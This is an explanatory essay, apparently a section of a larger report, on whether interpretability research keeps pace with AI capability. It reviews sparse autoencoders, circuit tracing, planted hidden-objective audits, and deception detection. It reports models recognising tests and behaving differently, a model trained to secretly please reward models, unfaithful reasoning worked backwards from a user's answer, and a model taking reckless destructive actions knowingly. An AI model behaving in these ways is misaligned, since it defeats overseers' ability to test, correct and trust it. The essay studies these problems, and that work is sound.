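Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, were two of the best-known critics of this kind of extrapolation. Marcus argued that networks that learn statistical patterns would remain unreliable at reasoning, and that making them larger would bring smaller and smaller improvements. LeCun thought a system that learns mainly from text would never understand the physical world as people and animals do, however large it became.

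AI progress has not stalled overall. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted major AI advances in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. These results are also hard to explain if models only repeat their training data, because nobody had written down the answers.

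But developers changed what they were scaling. Models still begin by learning to predict text, and Amodei told Patel that this stage continued to bring gains. Developers then add a growing amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Amodei said that scores on maths contests and many other tasks rise steadily each time developers multiply the amount of reinforcement learning, much as they did with text prediction. These results don't refute critics who claimed only that predicting ever more internet text would not be enough.

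Amodei sees this as consistent with his earlier view. In 2017 he argued in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that clever techniques mattered little compared with a few basic ingredients, including computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep getting better at. Reinforcement learning already counted as one such goal. His claim to consistency is fair, but a hypothesis broad enough to cover both methods is also harder to disprove.

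Patel raised another objection, loosely based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. If these systems really learned as people do, they would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed there was "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed it would not matter. A model begins with random numbers, whereas evolution has already given a baby's brain much of its structure, so he thought it fairer to compare training to something between evolution and a human childhood. His comparison may explain why training takes so much data, but it does not show whether the method will produce every human ability.

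The objection remains open for tasks whose results are hard to check. Klein pointed out in 2024 that code either runs or it doesn't, while nobody can quickly score a plan for a five-year-old's party. Amodei agreed then that coding agents would advance much faster. Two years later, his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" still concerned hard-to-check tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would learn to do them, because he already saw skills carrying over from tasks that a computer can check to those it can't. AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 do little to settle the question, since a computer can check a proof.

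### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than the expectation that progress would stall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

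The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure.

By the compounding formula, a model with 97 percent accuracy that made its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. This clustering helps with long tasks made up of steps that a model handles well. But it also makes errors harder to catch by asking again, since a model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong repeatedly.

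Kelly and colleagues selected the questions partly because at least one model had already failed them, so the scores overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Individual human testers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy on the whole set. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is compatible with LeCun's view that learning from language leaves gaps in a model's grasp of the physical world.

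Such failures are a reason to doubt that models can take over whole jobs soon, but they do little to ease concerns about control. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software but occasionally misreads a picture is harder to supervise than one whose abilities are all at the same level, because it is hard to predict from its successes where it will fail.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may keep improving but doubt that its effects will arrive at the same speed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A model may be able to plan a company's finances, but it can't move any money until somebody gives it access to the accounts. Organisations grant such access slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor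 restated their thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They told readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis does not depend on models being disappointing, so high test scores cannot refute it.

The economic evidence is mixed. According to Todd, AI had had no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, and most forecasters had expected none. But the survey participants had predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Companies don't usually spend that much on something they have no use for, although the sum is still small next to the world economy.

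Amodei accepts part of the argument. He described two fast exponentials to Patel, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. Large companies have to involve their lawyers, check security and explain the purchase to their managers before thousands of employees can use a new tool. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after powerful AI, or conceivably five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that spread to take decades.

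Patel suspected that "diffusion" was an excuse. An AI model can read all of a company's files in minutes, and a business can copy one that works well, so it should be easier to take on than a human employee. If companies still prefer to hire people, he argued, the models must lack something, such as the ability to learn a job over several months. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous and that his company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. The study is a reason to be wary of such impressions, but it tested earlier tools, and Amodei could also point to the models Anthropic had released.

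If Patel is right, test scores overstate what AI models can do. The scores could be accurate and Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that society has more time to respond than the scores would lead people to expect. Either argument, if correct, would weaken the case for urgency about jobs and economic growth.

Cybersecurity is different because attackers don't have to wait for their victims to adopt AI. A hospital may spend a year deciding whether its staff can use an AI agent, but it can't control whether a criminal uses one to break into its network. Amodei chose Claude Mythos Preview as his main example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a related reason. Its effects on security came within months, while legislation can take years.

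Developers also have a strong commercial reason to give their models more access. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer in October 2024, the model often clicked in the wrong place, and Amodei told Fridman that users could not leave it unattended for even a few minutes. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from roughly 15 percent at that time to 65 to 70 percent by early 2026. He told Patel that computer use still had to become more reliable. Once it did, he expected an AI to be able to do a video editor's job by searching the web, looking through earlier work and talking to the staff. Somebody would have to give the AI access for each of these tasks.

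## The claim that understanding lags behind

When Amodei told Ezra Klein in April 2024 that AI was advancing quickly relative to interpretability, researchers had tried their most promising method only on fairly small models, so Klein's remark about inchworms was roughly accurate. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published results from using the method on a commercial model. Researchers have since traced some of the steps by which models reach their answers, and Anthropic uses these methods to examine new models. But Amodei's claim was about relative speed, so it could still be true if models have advanced even faster.

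### Why neurons are hard to read

A neuron in an artificial network computes a single number from the numbers in the layer before it. The obvious way to understand a network is to find out what makes each neuron's number large. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that between 2014 and 2020, researchers managed this for some neurons in image recognition systems. They found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could also see that the car neuron drew on wheel neurons that were active for the area beneath the car.

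Amodei and Olah's new company began studying language models in 2021 and quickly found simple mechanisms in them for copying text and continuing a pattern. A few neurons represented recognisable words or concepts, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated ones.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The activity in one layer is a list of numbers, and a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers per layer, so at most 1,600 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1,600, or 2.5 percent. A model can therefore store far more than 1,600 concepts with little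 interference, provided that only a few are active at once. As a result, each neuron carries a small part of a great many concepts.

Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy networks. For large models it remains a working theory, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described as useful but not well tested.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Researchers find features by training a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity.

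The autoencoder receives x, the list of numbers from one layer of the model. For each of its features, it computes a weighted sum of those numbers and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This gives the feature's strength, fᵢ(x). The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed starting point that the autoencoder also learns. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

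‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets how heavily. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, stops the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. With no penalty, the autoencoder could use any combination of features that gave the right total, and with too high a penalty, it would switch them all off. A penalty between these extremes favors accounting for each piece of text with a few features that fit it closely.

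Nothing in the formula refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that the patterns that rebuild the model's activity most efficiently will also make sense to people, but they have to check this afterwards.

Templeton and colleagues tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in that layer's activity.

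To check what selected features meant, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated a feature matched its proposed label. The team also forced features to take high values and watched what the model did. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to scam emails. Claude normally refused a request to write an email asking someone for money, but when the researchers held the scam feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote one asking for $1 million.

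Experiments like this are better evidence than a plausible label because they show that the feature affects what the model does, though its effect may differ at ordinary strengths. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, seeking power and biding one's time, and warned readers not to infer too much from them. A model trained on many novels will represent betrayal whether or not it is disposed to betray anyone.

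*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had described the field's "ambitious dream" for such methods, known as enumerative safety. Researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that it would not do anything dangerous. Templeton and colleagues later applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list, even for the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

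Making the autoencoder bigger also brought diminishing returns. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest one were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65 percent in the largest. The largest autoencoder was 32 times the size of the smallest, but the number of live features rose only from about 1 million to 12 million. Better engineering can fix part of this problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) reported a version for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million features. The researchers set the number of active features directly instead of penalizing activity during training, and with some other changes they had few dead features even at the largest sizes.

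### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Even a complete list of a model's features would not explain how it gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a step of the model's computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

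They could not do this with the original neurons, so they built a more readable substitute, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model". In a language model, attention layers move information between words, and layers of neurons process the information at each word. The team trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to replace the neurons. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and, for each prompt, added terms to correct the substitute's errors. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. To get a diagram small enough to read, they removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

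Their introductory example was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reached its answer, "Austin", by reasoning in two steps or by repeating an association from its training text. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to activate others that made "Austin" a likely answer.

The diagram was only a hypothesis about Claude, since the researchers had drawn it from the substitute model. They tested it by altering features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

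This last test is the most convincing, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its answer to match the new state. But the team also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was reasoning in two steps and taking a shortcut at the same time.

Other examples were more surprising. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before it had written any of that line. The researchers had expected it to improvise. In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation the model couldn't do and suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the researchers found from its circuits that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. A person reading only the output would have had trouble telling this from real arithmetic.

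These examples were successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. The method also took attention patterns as given, so it could show that the model had used the user's suggested answer but not why the model had attended to that answer. They saw a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss a computation that mattered for safety.

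### A search for a planted flaw

Explaining how a model answers geography questions does not establish whether it is dangerous. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, also from March 2025, addressed that problem more directly. The researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked other teams to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Marks's team first gave the model fictional documents about reward models' supposed odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to cater to some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began catering to the others too, for instance by ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. It had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, and it did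 not reveal this when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

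This is good evidence that greater access helps auditors. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, which included documents describing the preferences the model was exploiting. Such documents might not exist for a flaw that arose by accident. The teams also knew there was something to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model with their circuit method. They found one feature that represented the fictional preferences. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 cases when they gave the model the same sentences without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. The researchers already knew the goal, so the experiment tested whether the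 method could explain a known flaw.

### The timetable in *The Urgency of Interpretability*

Amodei published his essay the month after these studies, which had made him more optimistic. He wrote that researchers could now trace a network's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He was also more worried, because he thought AI might be advancing too fast for this progress to matter.

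Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3 percent of a billion.

Both numbers in this fraction are uncertain. The 30 million appears to be the size of the largest autoencoder, including its dead features. Counting only the roughly 12 million live ones gives about 1.2 percent, though some of the dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in 10 million tokens. The billion is a guess. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total, and they wondered whether counting "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. Finding 3 percent of the features also wouldn't mean understanding 3 percent of the model, because common features matter in far more answers than rare ones, and a feature's label doesn't explain what the model uses it for. The 3 percent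 figure is best read as a rough statement that most of the work lay ahead.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years. Counting from April 2025, that means 2030 to 2035. He thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, developers would have powerful AI without the MRI for at least three years (2027 to 2030) and at most nine (2026 to 2035).

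If powerful AI arrived in the later range he gave Patel, early 2027 to early 2029, and his forecast for interpretability stayed the same, the gap would shrink to between one and eight years. It could even disappear, because he had bet on success *within* 5 to 10 years and did not rule out an earlier date. The one or two years he hoped to gain from export controls could matter at the short end of this range but would matter very little at the long end.

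In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, three to eight years before his forecast for the MRI. The two statements are compatible, since companies often set goals they don't expect to reach, and detecting most problems in current models is easier than diagnosing very advanced ones. But quoting only the goal makes Amodei sound much more confident than he was.

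### Interpretability in Anthropic's model reports

Anthropic has made some progress towards the goal by making interpretability part of how it examines new models. It describes these examinations in system cards, its long public reports on its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, has more than 20 pages on investigations of the model's internals.

An interpretability experiment exposed a serious weakness in Anthropic's behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0 percent on an existing set of tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, explained that the model was much better than earlier ones at recognising a test and behaving accordingly. Anthropic's team found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The misalignment rate rose to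 roughly 8 percent. This was a practical success for interpretability, although the team found the direction by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team also had only a partial idea of what else was going on inside the model.

Results on the next models were harder to interpret. Anthropic tried several methods as practical tools in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoders and the diagrams used to trace circuits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoted the company's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests led to modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or it might recognise harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, in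 which case the researchers had disabled a safeguard that would also work outside tests. Thezvi thought it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation was right.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. In the simplest sense, understanding had not fallen behind, since the analyses gave researchers important information about the newest model, but they had still not eliminated the behaviour.

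*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into a short list of words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity would alter the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to find what a given pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to say.

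The lens let researchers read concepts that a model was using but had not written down. In some tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". In a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Reading a list of words takes much less work than drawing a circuit. But the lens's inventors call it imperfect and incomplete. The basic version only finds concepts that fit into a single token, gives mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers, and cannot read most of the model's features.

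Sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work on a version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. Researchers outside the leading companies have much less to work with, because they need a model's parameters to study its internals. Also that month, He, Wang and colleagues, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), released sparse autoencoders for three of Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 models. The set covers only some layers of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

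Anthropic has been less successful at checking how well its methods work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it set a goal of including interpretability in its assessments of new models and validating its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned, both by October 1, 2026. In an update on October 19, Anthropic said that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, and that it had run and published exercises with misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal in its current form while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective.

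This goal differed from the one in Amodei's essay but bears directly on it. "Reliably detect most model problems" is a claim about a detection rate, and the way to estimate that rate is to plant problems and count how many the auditors find. The October update gave no such rate. With 2027 weeks away, Anthropic has shown that interpretability can detect some important problems, but not that it reliably detects most of them.

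### Google DeepMind's change of aims

The best support for Amodei's claim from outside Anthropic comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent years trying to close the gap. In late 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. Nanda had already favoured a more modest aim in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, identifying 90 percent of the concepts a model was using 90 percent of the time should be a real help if developers combined it with other safety methods.

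*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left a significant error when they rebuilt a model's activity, and the error showed "no signs of going away". When researchers disabled one component of a model, others could compensate, which hid what the first one did. Models had also become harder to study, because researchers had developed most of their methods on single, short answers, but the behaviour that now mattered often involved long written reasoning and agents that used tools over many steps.

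The team thought it had measured its progress badly. For much of 2024, it had tried to build autoencoders that reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. It succeeded, but couldn't say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. It learned more from putting autoencoders to use. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and this turned out to be mostly false. They concluded that autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

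The team now chooses what it calls proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that should indicate progress towards a safety goal. Finding the hidden goal in Marks's model is one example. The team starts with the simplest method, which may just be reading what the model wrote, and tries more complicated ones only if that fails. Nanda's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple method did better than more complex ones.

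DeepMind's team credited interpretability with real discoveries, such as planning and the recognition of familiar names, and said it could not rule out success for more ambitious work. But it judged nearly complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" only about seven months after Amodei had described the field as close to a breakthrough. They could both have been right, because Amodei wanted a reliable diagnosis, and a doctor can diagnose many diseases without a complete theory of the body. However, he was also relying on continued progress with features and circuits, which DeepMind had come to doubt.

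Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too early. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another, a longtime sceptic, called the disappointment "entirely foreseeable". The first commenter may be right about science in general, but an insight that takes 30 years to become useful would come too late for the problem Amodei described.

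### Whether the gap is widening

Capability and understanding have no common unit, so researchers cannot directly measure the gap between them. They can instead choose a standard of understanding and record how old a model is when they meet that standard for it. If the delay grows from one generation of models to the next, understanding is falling further behind. Amodei's remark to Klein about models from six months earlier was a rough version of this measure.

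| Standard of understanding | Model | Delay after the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Finding millions of features in one layer (Templeton and colleagues) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks |
| Tracing some of the steps behind about a quarter of the prompts tried (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months |
| Finding and suppressing the recognition of tests (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
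| Reliably detecting most problems | None so far | Still growing |

Researchers are keeping up by the modest standards. Anthropic can now apply some of its methods to a model before releasing it, whereas it identified the features of Claude 3 Sonnet after release. Researchers have not yet met the standard Amodei cares about most for any model, and until they do, the delay grows by a year every year. People who disagree about whether interpretability is catching up may have different standards in mind.

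The table also leaves out how much there is to understand. Each of Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams explained the choice of a single token, and an experienced researcher needed one or two hours to get the overall picture. At that rate, explaining every token in a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. An agent that works for a day produces far more text than that, so researchers would check only some of it and would have to know which parts to examine. If a method explains the same share of each token's computation as it did in 2025, it now covers a smaller share of what models do.

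Progress in AI could also speed up interpretability. Anthropic has already used one Claude model to label features found in another, and DeepMind's team reported that AI agents could carry out some investigations on their own. If most of the work is reading diagrams and testing hypotheses, cheaper and more capable agents could do thousands of hours of it overnight. Researchers would then have to decide how far to trust one model's explanation of another.

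A repeated audit would be a better measure than any of these. For each new model, a developer could train some copies with different hidden flaws and others with none, then give them all to auditors without telling them which were which. Half the auditors could examine the model's internals and half could not, but both groups would have the same training data and the same amount of time. The share of flaws the first group found would show how well developers understood their models, and its lead over the second group would show how much interpretability contributed. If the first group's share fell from one generation to the next, on flaws of similar difficulty, understanding would be falling further behind.

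Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, and researchers could improve their methods only for the kinds of flaw they know how to plant. DeepMind's team warned of this problem with proxy tasks in general. Even so, a series of tests with planted flaws would provide a numerical measure that could prove Amodei wrong, which his claim has lacked since 2024. Marks and colleagues ran an early version with one model and four teams. Anthropic's exercises with deliberately misaligned models could have extended it, but Anthropic carried out that part of its 2026 goal less fully than planned.

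## Whether controlling a model requires understanding it

A gap between capability and understanding threatens control only if controlling a model requires understanding it. Amodei thinks it does, at least for the most powerful systems. In April 2025 he wrote that many of the risks of generative AI were "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and would be much easier to deal with if people could see how models worked. His critics reply that engineers have made many technologies safe without understanding them in detail, and that interpretability may never give the assurance he wants.

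### The argument from opacity

Amodei did not set out his argument step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a model, so its developers cannot work out from the design how it will fail.
- They can test its behaviour, but a deceptive model may pass the tests because it is deceptive.
- They therefore need a check that does not rely on what the model says or does, and interpretability could provide one.

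Without such a check, developers could give a very capable system wide powers while it had aims they knew nothing about.

Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, show how hard failures are to predict. Amodei wrote that the only way to learn that a jailbreak exists is to find a prompt that works, so a long, unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. He hoped that researchers who could see inside a model might block all jailbreaks systematically.

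Deception is a harder problem because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers. Amodei compared behavioural testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. A tester may learn something from how they answer, but would be foolish to rely on what they say.

A short calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is hiding a dangerous aim. An honest model always passes the test, and a deceptive one passes with probability s. After one pass, the probability that the model is deceptive is:

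0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9)

If a deceptive model always passes, s is 1 and the probability that the model is deceptive stays at 10 percent, however many times the tester repeats the test. If a deceptive model gives itself away half the time, a single pass lowers the probability to about 5.3 percent, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.01 percent. Behavioural tests therefore help only if deceptive models sometimes fail them. Amodei's argument depends on future models being closer to the first case, or giving themselves away only in situations that testers haven't thought of.

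Like Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, made a test less informative by recognising it. In its system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results from one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. "We do not trust it to be representative," the company wrote of the model's behaviour there. Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised tests, but according to Upstox, an Indian financial site, Anthropic thought it could still learn about that model's important problems by combining better tests with interpretability and observation in pilot use.

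A model may behave better in a test it recognises without having a secret aim, just as people drive more carefully near a police car for innocent reasons. But the tester still learns less about how the model will behave elsewhere.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

Developers usually test a trained model on data they kept out of its training, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they measured loss. A model can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so only new examples show whether it has learned anything general.

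In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, Amodei applied this principle to alignment, the work of giving models the aims their developers intend. He compared training methods, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, to the training set, and said interpretability should serve as the test set. Interpretability can be an independent check because developers have not trained the model to look good on it.

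Developers would destroy that independence by training on the interpretability signal. Suppose a detector reads a model's internal activity, and training penalises the model whenever the detector finds signs of deception. Training changes the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty. This might remove the deception, or it might leave the deception in place and change only the pattern that the detector recognises. The penalty falls in both cases, so the developer can no longer tell from a clean reading whether the deception is gone.

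Amodei also advised developers not to consult the signal too many times while training one model. Suppose a scan catches a certain flaw 90 percent of the time. Each time a model fails the scan, the developer makes a small change that doesn't fix the flaw, then scans again. If the results are independent, at least one of ten flawed versions has a 65 percent chance of passing. The developer would then have unintentionally selected a model whose flaw the scan misses. Amodei thought information would leak into training much more slowly through repeated scans than through training directly on the signal.

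His medical comparison is hard to reconcile with this rule. He imagined developers scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again, as a doctor does with MRI. Each repair guided by a scan makes later scans a less independent test of the model. Developers could reserve some methods for a final test and use others to guide repairs, but then a model might fail that test after months of expensive training, when the pressure to release it would be strongest.

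A test set also needs known correct answers. When researchers test a model on unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs, they can check its answers against the correct labels. Nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models for testing a deception detector, only models with planted flaws. Amodei's comparison explains how to keep a good detector reliable, but developers would still have to establish that the detector works.

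Developers can also keep behavioural tests out of training. Interpretability adds the hope that a model's internal activity will be harder to fake than its answers.

### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain. They knew from experience what it did and what dose was safe. "The fallacy of inscrutability", a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, argues more generally that people can always understand a system at some higher level, from its purpose, design and record of inputs and results. Its makers decided that it was fit for use, and in Kroll's view they should not escape responsibility by calling it a mystery.

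Kroll is right about responsibility, but testing a drug like aspirin is a poor guide to testing AI models. Clinical trials work because later patients resemble those in the trial, and because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and agents encounter situations that testers did not anticipate.

People also control technologies they don't fully understand by limiting where they use them. Amodei noted that companies already keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set firm bounds on its errors. The law can have the same effect, for example where lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions.

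The research field of AI control takes this approach to models that may be hostile. Its researchers try to build safeguards that would hold even if a model were deceiving its developers. One commenter on the Alignment Forum wrote that such safeguards rest mostly on facts of the form "the AI can't do X". For example, a model without a network connection can't send stolen data to anybody, whatever its aims. This kind of control doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, but it does require an accurate estimate of what the model can do. It gets harder as models become more capable and customers ask for agents with more access.

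*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader case for testing, arguing that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. This is good advice for a coding assistant, but a developer can't safely give a model control of a power grid to find out whether it would abuse that control. Developers usually run a simulation instead, which is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the simulation as outside it.

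### Whether models have readable parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubted that researchers could ever reduce a model to parts that people can follow. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, does think AI could be harmful. He and Laura Hiscott compared models to the weather and the brain. The behaviour of both comes from huge numbers of weak interactions, and meteorologists can forecast rain without following each molecule of air.

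They argued that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably can't capture what a leading model does. The model's parameters take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of more than a billion to one. If so short an account were enough, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A summary also leaves out exceptional cases, where safety failures often arise.

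This is a serious objection to trying to rule out every danger by reading a model from end to end. It is a weaker objection to diagnosing a specific problem. A doctor can report a blocked artery without summarising the patient's whole body, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test is likewise looking for a single fact.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until they tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers later spent months identifying the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Their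 explanation became less accurate when they slightly changed the task's format.

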